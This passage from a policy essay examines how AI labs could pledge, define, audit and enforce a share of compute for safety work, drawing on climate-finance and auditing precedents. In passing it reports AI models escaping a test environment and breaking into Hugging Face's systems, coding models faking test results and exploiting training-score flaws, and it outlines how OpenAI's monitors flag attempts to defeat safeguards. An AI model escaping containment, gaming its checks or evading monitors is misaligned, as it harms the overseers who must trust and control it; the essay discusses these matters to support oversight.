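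Any change of definition, however small, requires recalculation because small changes accumulate. Ten successive changes that each lowered the floor by 4% would together lower it by a third. In Dean and Larsen's example, a lab that switched its denominator from all compute to research compute would have to convert a 20% promise into 29.4%. The two figures are equivalent only on the day of the switch, so the lab should publish both for at least a year.

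A lab will sometimes lack the records it needs to recalculate its baseline, for instance because a company it bought never logged its jobs. Most of the GHG Protocol's working group favoured using estimates in such cases and, as a last resort, stating that no recalculation was possible. A lab can estimate the acquired compute from electrical capacity and correct the figure once it has proper logs. Until then it should use the high end of the estimate, which gives it a reason to finish the logs quickly.

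The annual review has a precedent in the UNFCCC's Doha decisions, which required countries to revisit their targets by 2014. Countries could make a target stricter by lowering the permitted percentage of base-year emissions. The equivalent for a lab is a review that can only raise safety's percentage. Lowering it would be a new, weaker promise, and the lab should have to follow whatever procedure the commitment sets for weakening its terms.

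## Defining which work counts as safety

Even after a lab settles its denominator, it can meet its promise on paper by calling more of its existing work safety. The definition of safety work is the easiest term to stretch. Outsiders can count chips and check dates, but whether an experiment is safety research depends on why someone ran it and what the lab does with the result. Dean and Larsen list misclassified capability research and external compute among the loopholes that worry them most. A researcher labeling an experiment may sincerely believe, perhaps correctly, that it makes models safer, even if its main effect is to make them more capable.

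### Research with two uses

Some of the best-known safety research also made AI products better. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models using people's ratings of the models' answers, a method that safety researchers had helped develop. Raters preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. OpenAI then used nearly the same method to build ChatGPT. A lab could reasonably classify that research as safety, capabilities or product development.

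Current alignment work also serves both safety and the product. The work OpenAI described in August 2026 includes training models to be more honest about their abilities and to stop exploiting flaws in the scoring used to train them. A coding model that fakes its test results is both a safety problem and a bad product, so a lab would want to fix it even if safety were not a concern.

Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for this overlap in safety benchmarks. They calculated a capability score for each model from standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely safety scores correlated with it across models. Many correlated strongly, including scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. A lab could therefore train a bigger model, see its "safety" scores rise and present the training run as safety progress. A rising score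 on such a benchmark is weak evidence that anyone did safety work, though the benchmark can still be useful, since a truthful model is safer than an untruthful one.

A lab can also get closer to its commitment with little extra effort by counting safeguards that its products need anyway. For example, a company that sells a chatbot to banks has to stop it leaking account details, whatever the company thinks about AI risk.

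"Safety" can also extend beyond AI models. In 2026 IFP, an American think tank, proposed giving labs incentives to move resources out of automated AI research if it became dangerous enough. Some of those resources would go to research that makes further automation safer, either by improving the models or by "boosting societal resilience". That may be a good use of compute, but a definition this broad could let a lab that sells a tool for finding software bugs count much of the team that builds it as safety staff.

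### Anthropic's count for one week in July 2026

Anthropic published a figure of 6% for safety's share of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, put safety's share within AI-driven research and development at about 12%. EconoTimes instead described the 12% as the share of compute that AI-driven research used.

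If IT之家's version is right, safety took 12% of Anthropic's compute for AI-driven research and 6% of its research compute overall. AI-driven work then took at most about half of all research compute, because 12% of half is 6% of the whole. If it took a quarter, safety's share of the remaining research compute was 4%. In either case, AI-driven work made up about twice as large a share of safety research as of Anthropic's research overall. A lab in this position could truthfully advertise either 6% or 12% as safety's share.

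Anthropic defined safety work strictly. It counted work that advances both safety and capabilities as capabilities, and it excluded the compute that runs its safeguard classifiers. IT之家 reports that the company therefore calls the result conservative. The definition matters because Anthropic could report 20% by relabelling only 15% of its other research as safety.

A single week of data can't show a trend and may not be typical. Suppose a safety team uses 2% of research compute for three weeks and 18% in the fourth, when it runs a large experiment. Its average is 6%, but no single week is close to that. Anthropic also expects its numbers to change if labs coordinate on slowing down.

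The share can also fall for good reasons. If Anthropic's safety researchers found a way to run the same experiments on half the compute, and nothing else changed, their share would drop from 6% to about 3%. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share doesn't represent the whole effort. This is a fair defence of a low share but a weaker defence of a falling one, unless the lab can point to the more efficient method.

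### OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead

OpenAI published a larger-sounding figure in August 2026, after models it was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI code. OpenAI responded by expanding its monitoring. In the new system, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it generates. They pass suspicious cases to larger AI systems, which check the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards.

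The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers, though OpenAI says this varies a lot between workloads. At the time, it covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations that involved tools, for models above a certain capability. For Astra, then unreleased, it covered all inference with tools. News reports described this less precisely. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described an additional 20% burden on "aspects of training". *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) applied the figure to whatever the system covers, and added that OpenAI would not bill customers for it.

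This does not mean that OpenAI spends 20% of its compute on safety. Even if a lab monitored everything it did, adding 20 units of compute for monitoring to every 100 units of other work would make monitoring a sixth of the total.

A carelessly worded pledge could make monitoring look like a larger share of a lab's compute than it is. Suppose a lab uses 50 units of compute for research and 50 to run finished models, and monitoring those models adds 20% to the compute needed to run them. Monitoring then takes 10 units, or 9% of the new total of 110. But if the lab had promised "safety compute equal to 20% of our research compute", those 10 units would satisfy the promise even if it funded no safety experiments. If the lab then doubled its use of AI agents, its monitoring would also double, and it could announce that it had doubled its safety compute.

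There is still a good case for counting monitoring costs somewhere. Monitoring can stop harm today, which research often can't. When OpenAI's system generates its highest-priority alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The lab also sacrifices compute to run the monitoring, especially if it can't pass the cost on. And if monitoring doesn't count toward a commitment at all, a lab that is short of chips has a reason to cut back on it to protect its research quota.

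The best solution is to make one commitment for operating safeguards and another for the minimum spent on research. The safeguards commitment should specify coverage, such as monitoring every agent that can use tools, rather than spending, because a cheaper monitor that catches just as much is an improvement. If one percentage covered both safeguards and research, growth in monitoring could hide a cut in research.

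### The dispute over $100 billion of climate finance

Rich countries have had a similar argument about climate finance for over a decade. At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, they set a goal of mobilising $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. The funding was supposed to be "new and additional", but governments never agreed on what that meant or which projects counted.

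The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has kept the best-known tally. Its critics arrived at very different totals:

| Year | OECD's total | Rival total |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 (annual average) | $57 billion | $2.2 billion (India's finance ministry) |
| 2020 | $83.3 billion | $21–24.5 billion (Oxfam) |
| 2022 | $115.9 billion | $28–35 billion (Oxfam) |

India's finance ministry counted only money that dedicated climate funds had already paid out. Oxfam, a development charity, started from the donors' own reports but counted only the value of a loan's cheap terms, since the borrower has to repay the rest. It also discounted projects in which climate was one aim among several. Among donors, the European Commission counted 40% of such projects' cost, while some countries counted all of it.

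The agreement had so few rules that nothing in it stopped governments from reporting odd projects as climate spending. In *Rich nations say they're spending billions to fight climate change* (2023), Reuters found that they had reported a coal plant in Bangladesh, a hotel expansion in Haiti and a chain of chocolate and gelato shops in Asia.

The OECD's reading was defensible, because the goal was to "mobilise" money from many sources, public and private, and a loan is mobilised money. India's total was probably too narrow, since ordinary development banks also pay for solar plants and flood defences. The text allowed both readings, so nobody could settle whether rich countries had met the goal. They met it in 2022, two years late, by the OECD's count, but were still far short by Oxfam's.

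The rival counts show a similar trend, however. From 2020 to 2022 the OECD's total rose by 39% and the midpoint of Oxfam's range by 38%. Even a contested definition can be used to track whether effort is growing, as long as it stays the same. A lab therefore has reason to publish its safety share under one fixed definition, even if critics would have preferred another.

### Four rules for deciding what counts

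A drafter can narrow the definition in several ways. The table applies four of them to an imaginary lab with 100 units of compute, 23 of which it wants to count as safety. The closed list in this example names alignment research, tests for dangerous capabilities and monitoring of the lab's own agents. The law requires the weapons tests, and customers insist on the cheating fix and the misuse classifiers. The lab publishes only its alignment research.

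| Activity | Compute | Closed list | Mixed work excluded | Beyond law and product needs | Published work only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tests of whether models can help build biological weapons | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Training a coding model not to cheat | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitoring the lab's own agents | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Classifiers that block misuse by customers | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
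| **Total** | **23** | **11** | **15** | **9** | **4** |

**A closed list** names the activities that count and excludes everything else. It lets people argue about what counts before anyone has a number to defend. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets two tests that suit such a list. Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, and the definition should still work when companies reframe what they do. An entry like "evaluations" fails the second test because it would cover a coding test that the lab runs for marketing.

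A list of safety work wrongly excludes new kinds of work. A list from 2020 would have left out monitoring models' written reasoning, which is now part of OpenAI's system. India's count had a similar flaw because it recognised only special-purpose funds. A lab can add entries once a year if it converts the percentage each time, as it should whenever the definition changes.

**Counting mixed work as capabilities**, as Anthropic did and as Dean and Larsen propose, removes the largest pool of work that a lab could relabel. Westover and Sheffield, whose aim is instead to cap capability research, think it much better to label harmless work as capabilities than to let real capability research escape the cap. They note that a definition could class everything an AI company does as capabilities, which would be simple and very hard to game. A safety floor can't use that definition, because nothing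 would count towards the floor.

Dean and Larsen's definitions leave the line between capabilities work and other research unclear. They define capabilities compute as work with "any positive capabilities effects", but their category for other research allows minimal effects. Almost any experiment on a large model teaches the lab something about building models, so someone has to judge which effects are minimal. Ignoring activities that use little compute, as Westover and Sheffield propose, would reduce the number of judgments. A lab could classify its largest jobs carefully and apply a simple default to the rest.

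The rule excludes some of the most useful safety work, including the training that stops models from cheating. It could also push safety researchers towards projects that no product team would ever want. Counting half of each mixed project might soften the rule, but the donors' varying percentages show how labs could inflate the fraction. Partial credit would also give labs a reason to attach a small safety component to a large training run.

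**Counting only work beyond what law or products require** comes closest to what most people want from a promise, which is extra effort. But it depends on knowing what the lab would have done otherwise. A lab can always claim that its work on honesty was extra because customers would have tolerated a less honest model, and outsiders can't check.

The phrase "new and additional" caused this problem in climate finance. In *Seeing Double* (2023), the charity CARE counted only money beyond rich countries' old promise to give 0.7% of national income in aid. By that test, less than a tenth of the public climate finance those countries reported for 2011–2020 was additional. The share would be higher if measured against what each country gave in 2009, because most had never reached 0.7%.

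This rule also stops counting good work once it becomes normal. If a new law requires the weapons tests that a lab already runs, the lab's counted total falls even though it has cut nothing, which gives it a reason to oppose the law. A drafter who wants extra effort can get most of it more simply by setting the starting floor no lower than what safety received before.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project proposed **counting only published work** toward a 25% minimum for safety compute. Auditors would check that the lab had published all the code and outputs from that compute, with limited exceptions, so they would not have to decide whether a project was safety research. A lab that used its safety compute to build better models would be giving its methods to competitors, and outsiders could easily spot flagrant cases.

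Using publication as the test for safety work is a clever way to avoid the problem of classification, and it lets other labs use the results. But it works only if labs want to keep their capability research secret. Google published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, in 2017, and companies that release their models' weights often describe their training methods too. A lab that is happy to share capability research could fill its safety quota with it, and publishing that research would also speed up other labs.

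The rule also excludes work that a lab is right to keep private. Detailed results on biological weapons could help someone build one, and a full description of a monitoring system could help an attacker, or a model, evade it. Even the most open option in the *AI 2040 transparency plan* would keep model weights, much of the training data and some other sensitive information inside the data centres. A promise that allows "limited exceptions" should therefore include a numerical limit. For example, unpublished work could make up at most a fifth of the total, provided that an outside reviewer sees it.

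The strongest definition for a research floor uses a closed list, excludes mixed work, and makes publication the default. The imaginary lab could then count its 4 units of alignment research and 1 of its 2 units of weapons tests toward the floor. It would report its 9 units of monitoring and classifiers separately, under a promise about coverage.

The lab should settle this definition before it picks a percentage. The imaginary lab already reports 23% under the loose definition, so it could meet a 20% promise without doing any more safety research. To meet a 10% promise under the strict definition, it would have to double its safety research.

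## Having outsiders verify the numbers

A strict definition of safety work doesn't help outsiders much if the lab does all the counting. Anthropic measured its own 6% figure in July 2026. The public only learned how little compute OpenAI's Superalignment team had because people who knew its work talked to reporters.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposed regular reports of how a lab uses its compute, checked by an independent auditor. He calls these reports verified compute allocation disclosures, or VCAD. A week later, Dean and Larsen set out a procedure for producing them. All three want to slow AI development by limiting capability research, but the same records would show whether safety gets the share of compute a lab promised.

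### From the job log to the published report

The lab first logs every workload, meaning every job that runs on its chips. The entry for a research job includes the chips and hours used, the code and the datasets. The entry for a conversation with a model includes the account, the model, the amount of text and the transcript, unless the lab has agreed not to keep the data.

Log entries also link to one another. If an AI agent launches a training job, the job's entry identifies the agent. These links help because a job's purpose often isn't visible in the job itself. A lab might run the same test to look for dangerous behaviour or to pick the best version of a new product, and the log would show which project the test was for. Entries for monitoring jobs link to the work being monitored, so an auditor could also use the log to check a promise that monitors cover every agent.

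Next, the lab converts all its GPU-hours into one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and classifies the jobs, partly with AI models and partly by hand. The lab then estimates how much of its compute sat idle. Idle chips produce no log entries, so one way to do this is to subtract the logged hours from the hours available. For example, 100,000 H100-equivalents can supply 33.6 million hours in two weeks. If the log shows 31.2 million, the other 2.4 million hours (7%) were either idle or spent on work missing from the log.

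The lab publishes the results, for example every two weeks. Dean and Larsen want each report to include the method, the chip-conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. They also want each report to describe perhaps 30 projects outside capability research. The lab would draw these at random, weighted by compute, so that larger projects come up more often.

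Even a sample this small would be a useful check. If a fraction $m$ of the compute that a lab labels as safety is really capability work, the chance that 30 independent draws include at least some of it is

$$1 - (1 - m)^{30}$$

This is 45% when $m$ is 2%, 79% when it is 5% and 96% when it is 10%. Over a year of reports every two weeks, even half a percent would almost certainly turn up. But readers would see only the lab's own descriptions, and a two-sentence description can make a capability project sound like safety research, so someone has to compare the descriptions with the code.

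Checking the figures is part of the auditor's job, but the lab may do some of it before the audit, which is the last step. Dean and Larsen expect that a chief executive and board who have to sign these figures will want to be sure they are true, especially if false statements carry legal liability. They published their proposal quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail" of it.

### Visible compute and hidden compute

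An auditor has to establish both that the lab used its visible compute as claimed and that it has no hidden compute. Lifland distinguishes the two because a lab could evade almost any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on chips the auditor doesn't know about.

When a lab commits a share of its compute to safety, chips hidden from the auditor can make that share look larger than it is. Suppose a lab shows its auditor 100,000 H100-equivalents, and safety gets 20,000 of them. If the lab has another 50,000 elsewhere, safety's true share is 13.3%, not 20%, even though every entry in the log is accurate.

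An auditor can check how a lab used the compute in its log by reading the code behind a job and asking what the lab did with the result. The auditor can look for compute missing from the log by comparing the log with the lab's chip purchases, leases and electricity use. For example, a lab that draws 100 megawatts should have about 90,000 H100-equivalents, at roughly 1.1 kilowatts each, so the lab would need to explain a log that covered only 60,000.

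A fixed-amount commitment is much easier to verify, because an auditor can confirm that the safety team has 20,000 H100-equivalents without knowing what the rest of the lab has. But this advantage doesn't make up for the dilution that growth causes.

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure could verify a slowdown, because a lab under a strict limit would have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure. Errors can come from work missing from the log, jobs run on outside chips, mislabelled research and poor chip conversions, and any of these can be an honest mistake.

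How much a 6% error matters depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is 6% of the lab's total compute, a reported safety share of 20% might be only 14%, and a reported 4% might be nothing. If it is 6% of the reported figure, the true share behind a reported 20% would be at least 18.8%. A drafter should therefore set the permitted error as a percentage of the reported safety share. The pressure to cheat may also be weaker than Dean and Larsen assume, since a lab gives up less under a modest safety floor than under a deep cut in capability research.

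### Embedded evaluators in late 2026

No leading lab appears to publish an audited report of this kind, but Anthropic and OpenAI have embedded evaluators, who are staff of outside organisations working inside the company. In September 2026 Anthropic promised such evaluators permanent access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). OpenAI's chief executive also promised "employee-like access", and the company announced its first four assessors in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

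| Lab | Evaluator | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Dangerous or misaligned model behaviour, and safeguards |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, and monitoring |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of internal alignment tests |
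| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models in training |

Safety's share of compute is not among these subjects. The closest anyone has come to verifying it is METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff reviewed internal data on training compute and headcount and held about fifteen interviews. The internal data was the right kind for checking safety's share, but METR used it to estimate the pace of improvement.

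If Anthropic promised a share of its compute to safety, its embedded evaluators could check that promise without a new mandate. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists verifying that a lab keeps its safety commitments among the things embedded evaluators can do.

The terms at Anthropic are fairly generous. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

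OpenAI's pilots are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project and says the nonprofit's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings.

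Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

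Access to employees matters a great deal for verifying a compute promise, because it was employees who revealed the Superalignment team's shortage. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo Research can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. If an auditor on the same terms heard from staff that a safety team was short of chips, it would need the job log to prove it.

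### Audits required by law

Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the California legislature has passed SB 813, a bill under which the state would certify independent organisations to test frontier models by January 2028.

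These states let companies design their own safety practices and then check the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) calls this approach an important first step. California's existing frontier AI law, SB 53, requires companies to publish a safety framework, and Dean and Larsen suggest starting by putting compute disclosures in it. A lab could put its safety resource commitment in the same document. An auditor comparing the lab's conduct with its framework would then have to check the commitment too.

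An annual audit is too slow to be the only check. A lab whose compute triples every year could underfund safety for eleven months and catch up before the audit, unless the auditor examines the whole year's logs.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Anthropic has said that money from a common pool or from government would be better, but that neither source exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is also the largest customer for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. METR takes no payment from the labs but accepts free use of their models. Stan reports that its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

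The best evidence on whether such arrangements matter comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. State rules required plants with high pollution potential to have an annual environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

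- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, known as back-checks.
- In the second year, they tied part of the auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the legal limit for particles in smoke, but back-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, as one would expect if they were choosing numbers to keep their clients out of trouble.

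Auditors in the reformed group were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The reform also cut the plants' emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, or a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

The researchers tested these reforms as a package, so we can't tell from the result how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. The regulator could punish plants that broke the limits, whereas nobody can yet fine a lab for giving safety too little compute. Honest reports might therefore change a lab's behaviour less than they changed the plants'.

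Still, AI labs could copy most of the package. They could pay into a common fund, and an outside body could draw each lab's auditor by lot from a list of qualified firms. Even with only four firms on the list, a lab couldn't shop for a lenient one. A levy of 0.1% on compute spending would be enough to start. At that rate, Anthropic would have contributed about $10 million in the third quarter of 2026. For comparison, METR secured around $71 million in commitments over six months for all its work.

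Checking an auditor's work should be easier at a lab than at a factory. An engineer who returns to a factory later measures different smoke, but a second auditor at a lab can reclassify exactly the same jobs from the job log, provided that the lab can't edit the log in the meantime.

### When auditors approve a bad baseline

Honest auditors can approve a misleading number if the rules allow it. Forest carbon projects earn credits for preventing deforestation and sell them to companies that want to offset their emissions. The number of credits depends on a baseline, a forecast of how much forest would have disappeared without the project. Project developers made these forecasts under a certification scheme's rules and hired accredited auditors to check that they had followed those rules.

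*Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (West, Wunder and colleagues, Science, 2023) tested the forecasts by comparing each of 26 projects in six countries with similar forest that no project protected. Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. The projects with enough public data were expected to generate up to 89 million credits, each for one tonne of carbon dioxide, but only about 5.4 million (6%) corresponded to real reductions.

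Verra, the organisation that certified the projects, disputed the result, saying the comparison areas didn't reflect local conditions at the sites. The exact figure is uncertain because nobody can observe what would have happened to a protected forest without protection. But the gap is large enough that even a sizeable error would not eliminate it. Verra has since changed its rules so that developers no longer produce their own deforestation baselines.

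A lab could get the same kind of empty approval from an audit that checks only its GPU-hours. The imaginary lab in the previous section counted 23% of its compute as safety under a loose definition and 5% under a strict one. An auditor could confirm every GPU-hour behind the 23% and find no errors. An audit of a compute promise should therefore also cover the definition and the baseline. At a minimum, the auditor should report whether the lab has changed either since making the promise, and what the share would have been under the original terms.

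### Limited and reasonable assurance

An auditor could check a compute share at either of the two levels used for company emissions, limited or reasonable assurance. Both opinions concern only "material" errors, meaning those large enough to affect a reader's decisions. The difference lies in how much work the auditor does before signing:

| What the auditor checks | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
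|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Compares the total with the previous quarter's and asks about large changes | Matches it to chip purchases, leases and power bills, and visits data centres |
| Job log | Reads how the log works and traces a few jobs | Tests throughout the quarter whether the log captures every job |
| Classification | Reads the definition and asks about surprising entries | Classifies a large random sample independently |
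| Safety team's access | Asks the team whether it got its chips | Compares its requests and reservations with what it received |

Limited assurance would be worth having. An auditor who only asked the Superalignment team how OpenAI calculated its 20% would probably have learned in the first week that the team had never been told.

But a light check can't support a precise figure. Suppose a lab reports a 20% safety share, and its auditor samples 30 safety jobs, weighted by compute, and finds that 3 are really capability work. The best estimate is that 10% of the reported safety compute is mislabelled, which would make the true share 18%. With so small a sample, the mislabelled portion could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%, which would put the true share between 14.7% and 19.6%. A sample of about 400 jobs with the same error rate would narrow that range to between 17.4% and 18.6%.

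The commitment needs a separate rule for materiality, the size of error an auditor will tolerate. An auditor who tolerates errors of up to 5% of the reported figure could approve a reported share of 20.4% when the true share is 19.4%, which is below a 20% floor. The lab can reduce this risk by aiming for 21% or 22%. The commitment can also require the auditor to state separately whether the lab met the floor.

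It makes sense to ask for reasonable assurance on the lab's total compute and the safety team's chips from the start, because an auditor can count both. Classification can begin with limited assurance while auditors and labs learn to apply the definition, then move to reasonable assurance after a year. California's 2023 law on company emissions reports, SB 253, also starts with limited assurance and requires reasonable assurance from 2030, but AI labs change too quickly to wait that long.

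An auditor can't do all of this every two weeks. A workable compromise is to run automated checks on each two-weekly report and a full audit every quarter, when the floor is recalculated anyway.

### Keeping secrets

Labs have real reasons to keep their compute data private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training details as examples of commercially sensitive information. A report every two weeks could reveal when a lab begins a major training run, because capability research would suddenly take a larger share of compute.

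Anthropic redacted parts of METR's study of the company, saying the information could help other developers move faster. As a result, readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

This should be less of a problem for a compute share, since the main conclusion is a single percentage, which reveals little about how the lab trains its models. The lab could publish quarterly shares and give the auditor the two-weekly figures and the absolute totals. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but less necessary than verification. But if the promise is public, the public needs to know at least whether the lab kept it.

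Auditors can also leak data. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. A log of everything a frontier lab runs would be a much more attractive target, so the auditor should read it on the lab's premises rather than take a copy.

Engineers are working on equipment that would verify compute use while revealing less. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes taps on a data centre's network and a sealed environment that would repeat some of the computation and release only a report in a format agreed beforehand. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) judges that tools for verifying a treaty between rival states aren't ready to deploy. The United Nations brief *Verification of frontier AI* (2025)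 is more hopeful, and counts the amount and allocation of compute among the things that can be verified now or soon. Verification is easier when a lab invites an auditor in, because the lab can open its records.

### Skill and capture

Few organisations have all the skills this work needs. Most accountants can match an inventory to invoices but would need an AI researcher to tell them whether an experiment on reward signals is safety research, and most AI researchers would need an accountant's help with the invoices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes a similar point from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. An accounting firm could check the total and hire AI researchers to check what was classified as safety research.

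The number of people required looks manageable. METR's study at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks. If each quarterly compute audit took the same effort, auditing five labs would require about a dozen full-time people. The number could be several times higher in the first year, when every lab's log works differently.

Capture of the verifier by the lab is harder to fix. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to lab employees, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. METR itself discloses the social ties. Gyges argues that the independence rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Commercial ties can also threaten independence. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered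 buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion.

METR has since published at least one finding that Anthropic can't have welcomed. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That is evidence of independent judgment, but it doesn't answer Gyges's point about revocable access, because an evaluator that could lose its access has a reason to be selective about which disagreements it raises.

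A commitment can protect its auditor's independence. The lab can appoint the auditor for a fixed term, such as three years, and agree to publish the auditor's own account if the lab ends the contract early. It can also bar the auditor's staff from holding shares in the lab and from taking a job there for a year or two after the contract ends.

The lab should not be able to delay bad news either. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but not for a missed compute floor, because the quarter is already over and publishing the shortfall endangers nobody.

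## Making it costly to miss, weaken or drop the commitment

An audit can show that a lab missed its safety floor, but the lab loses little unless the commitment attaches a consequence to missing it. The commitment needs a separate clause for each of three events: a shortfall, where the lab gives safety fewer resources than it promised while the promise stands; an amendment, where it changes the terms; and a withdrawal, where it ends the commitment. A lab under pressure will choose whichever option has the mildest consequences. If a shortfall carries a heavy penalty but the lab can amend the promise overnight, it can lower the floor the week before it would have missed it.

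### Making up a shortfall

The lab should give its safety team its share of compute every quarter, since it recalculates the floor then anyway. A quarterly average alone is too loose, because a lab could give the team nothing for six weeks and 37% of its compute for the next seven, and still average 20%. Nobody can run a long experiment on that schedule, so the commitment should also set a minimum for every two-week report, such as half the floor.

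Suppose a lab promised 20% of its compute but gives only 15% in a quarter when it uses 100 million H100-equivalent hours. It should record the missing 5 million hours as 5 percentage points owed, just as it does with compute that the team saves for later. If the lab's compute has tripled by the time it makes up the shortfall, it will owe 15 million hours.

Even then, the lab has used its safety team's compute without penalty. A surcharge fixes this by making the lab provide more than it missed, perhaps 6.25 points for every 5, within two quarters. If the team can't use that much compute at once, it should be able to pass the excess to outside researchers.

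The safety team's right to save unused compute needs limits too, because executives could press the team to "save" chips that it needs now. The commitment could cap the savings at 10 points and let the team save compute only when its head requests it in writing. Savings left over after a year should go to outside researchers, because returning them to the general pool would reward the lab for delay.

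A share commitment needs few excuses for non-delivery. If a chip shipment arrives late, the lab's total and safety's allotment shrink together.

### What Enel paid for missing its target

Sustainability-linked bonds show how automatic penalties work. The issuer borrows at a set interest rate and promises to reach an environmental target by a set date. If it misses the target, the rate usually rises (a "step-up"). The Italian power company Enel issued the first such bond in 2019, according to S&P Global (2023).

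Enel promised to reduce the greenhouse gases it emitted per unit of electricity by the end of 2023, but missed its target. Bloomberg's *Top Issuer in $250 Billion ESG Bond Market Risks Trigger Event* cited an analysis that attributed the miss to changes in European energy policy, which had delayed the closure of coal plants. Enel still had to pay an extra quarter of a percentage point in interest on ten bonds that made up about a third of its sustainability-linked debt, the trade magazine IPE reported.

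The penalty trigger in one Enel bond worked well. Under the bond's terms, published by WBCSD, the higher rate starts in the first interest period after an outside expert publishes a report on the company's emissions. Neither the lenders nor a court has to decide whether the company had a good excuse. A lab's commitment could tie the penalty to the auditor's quarterly report in the same way, and also count a quarter as a miss if no report appears by the deadline.

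The penalty was small. The analysis that Bloomberg cited put the extra interest at about $27 million a year on almost $11 billion of bonds. IEEFA, an energy finance research institute, called the potential cost insignificant to Enel's finances. Enel had also linked a €13.5 billion credit line to the same target, but BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that the interest rate step-up was only five basis points, which is less than €7 million a year even if Enel borrowed the full amount.

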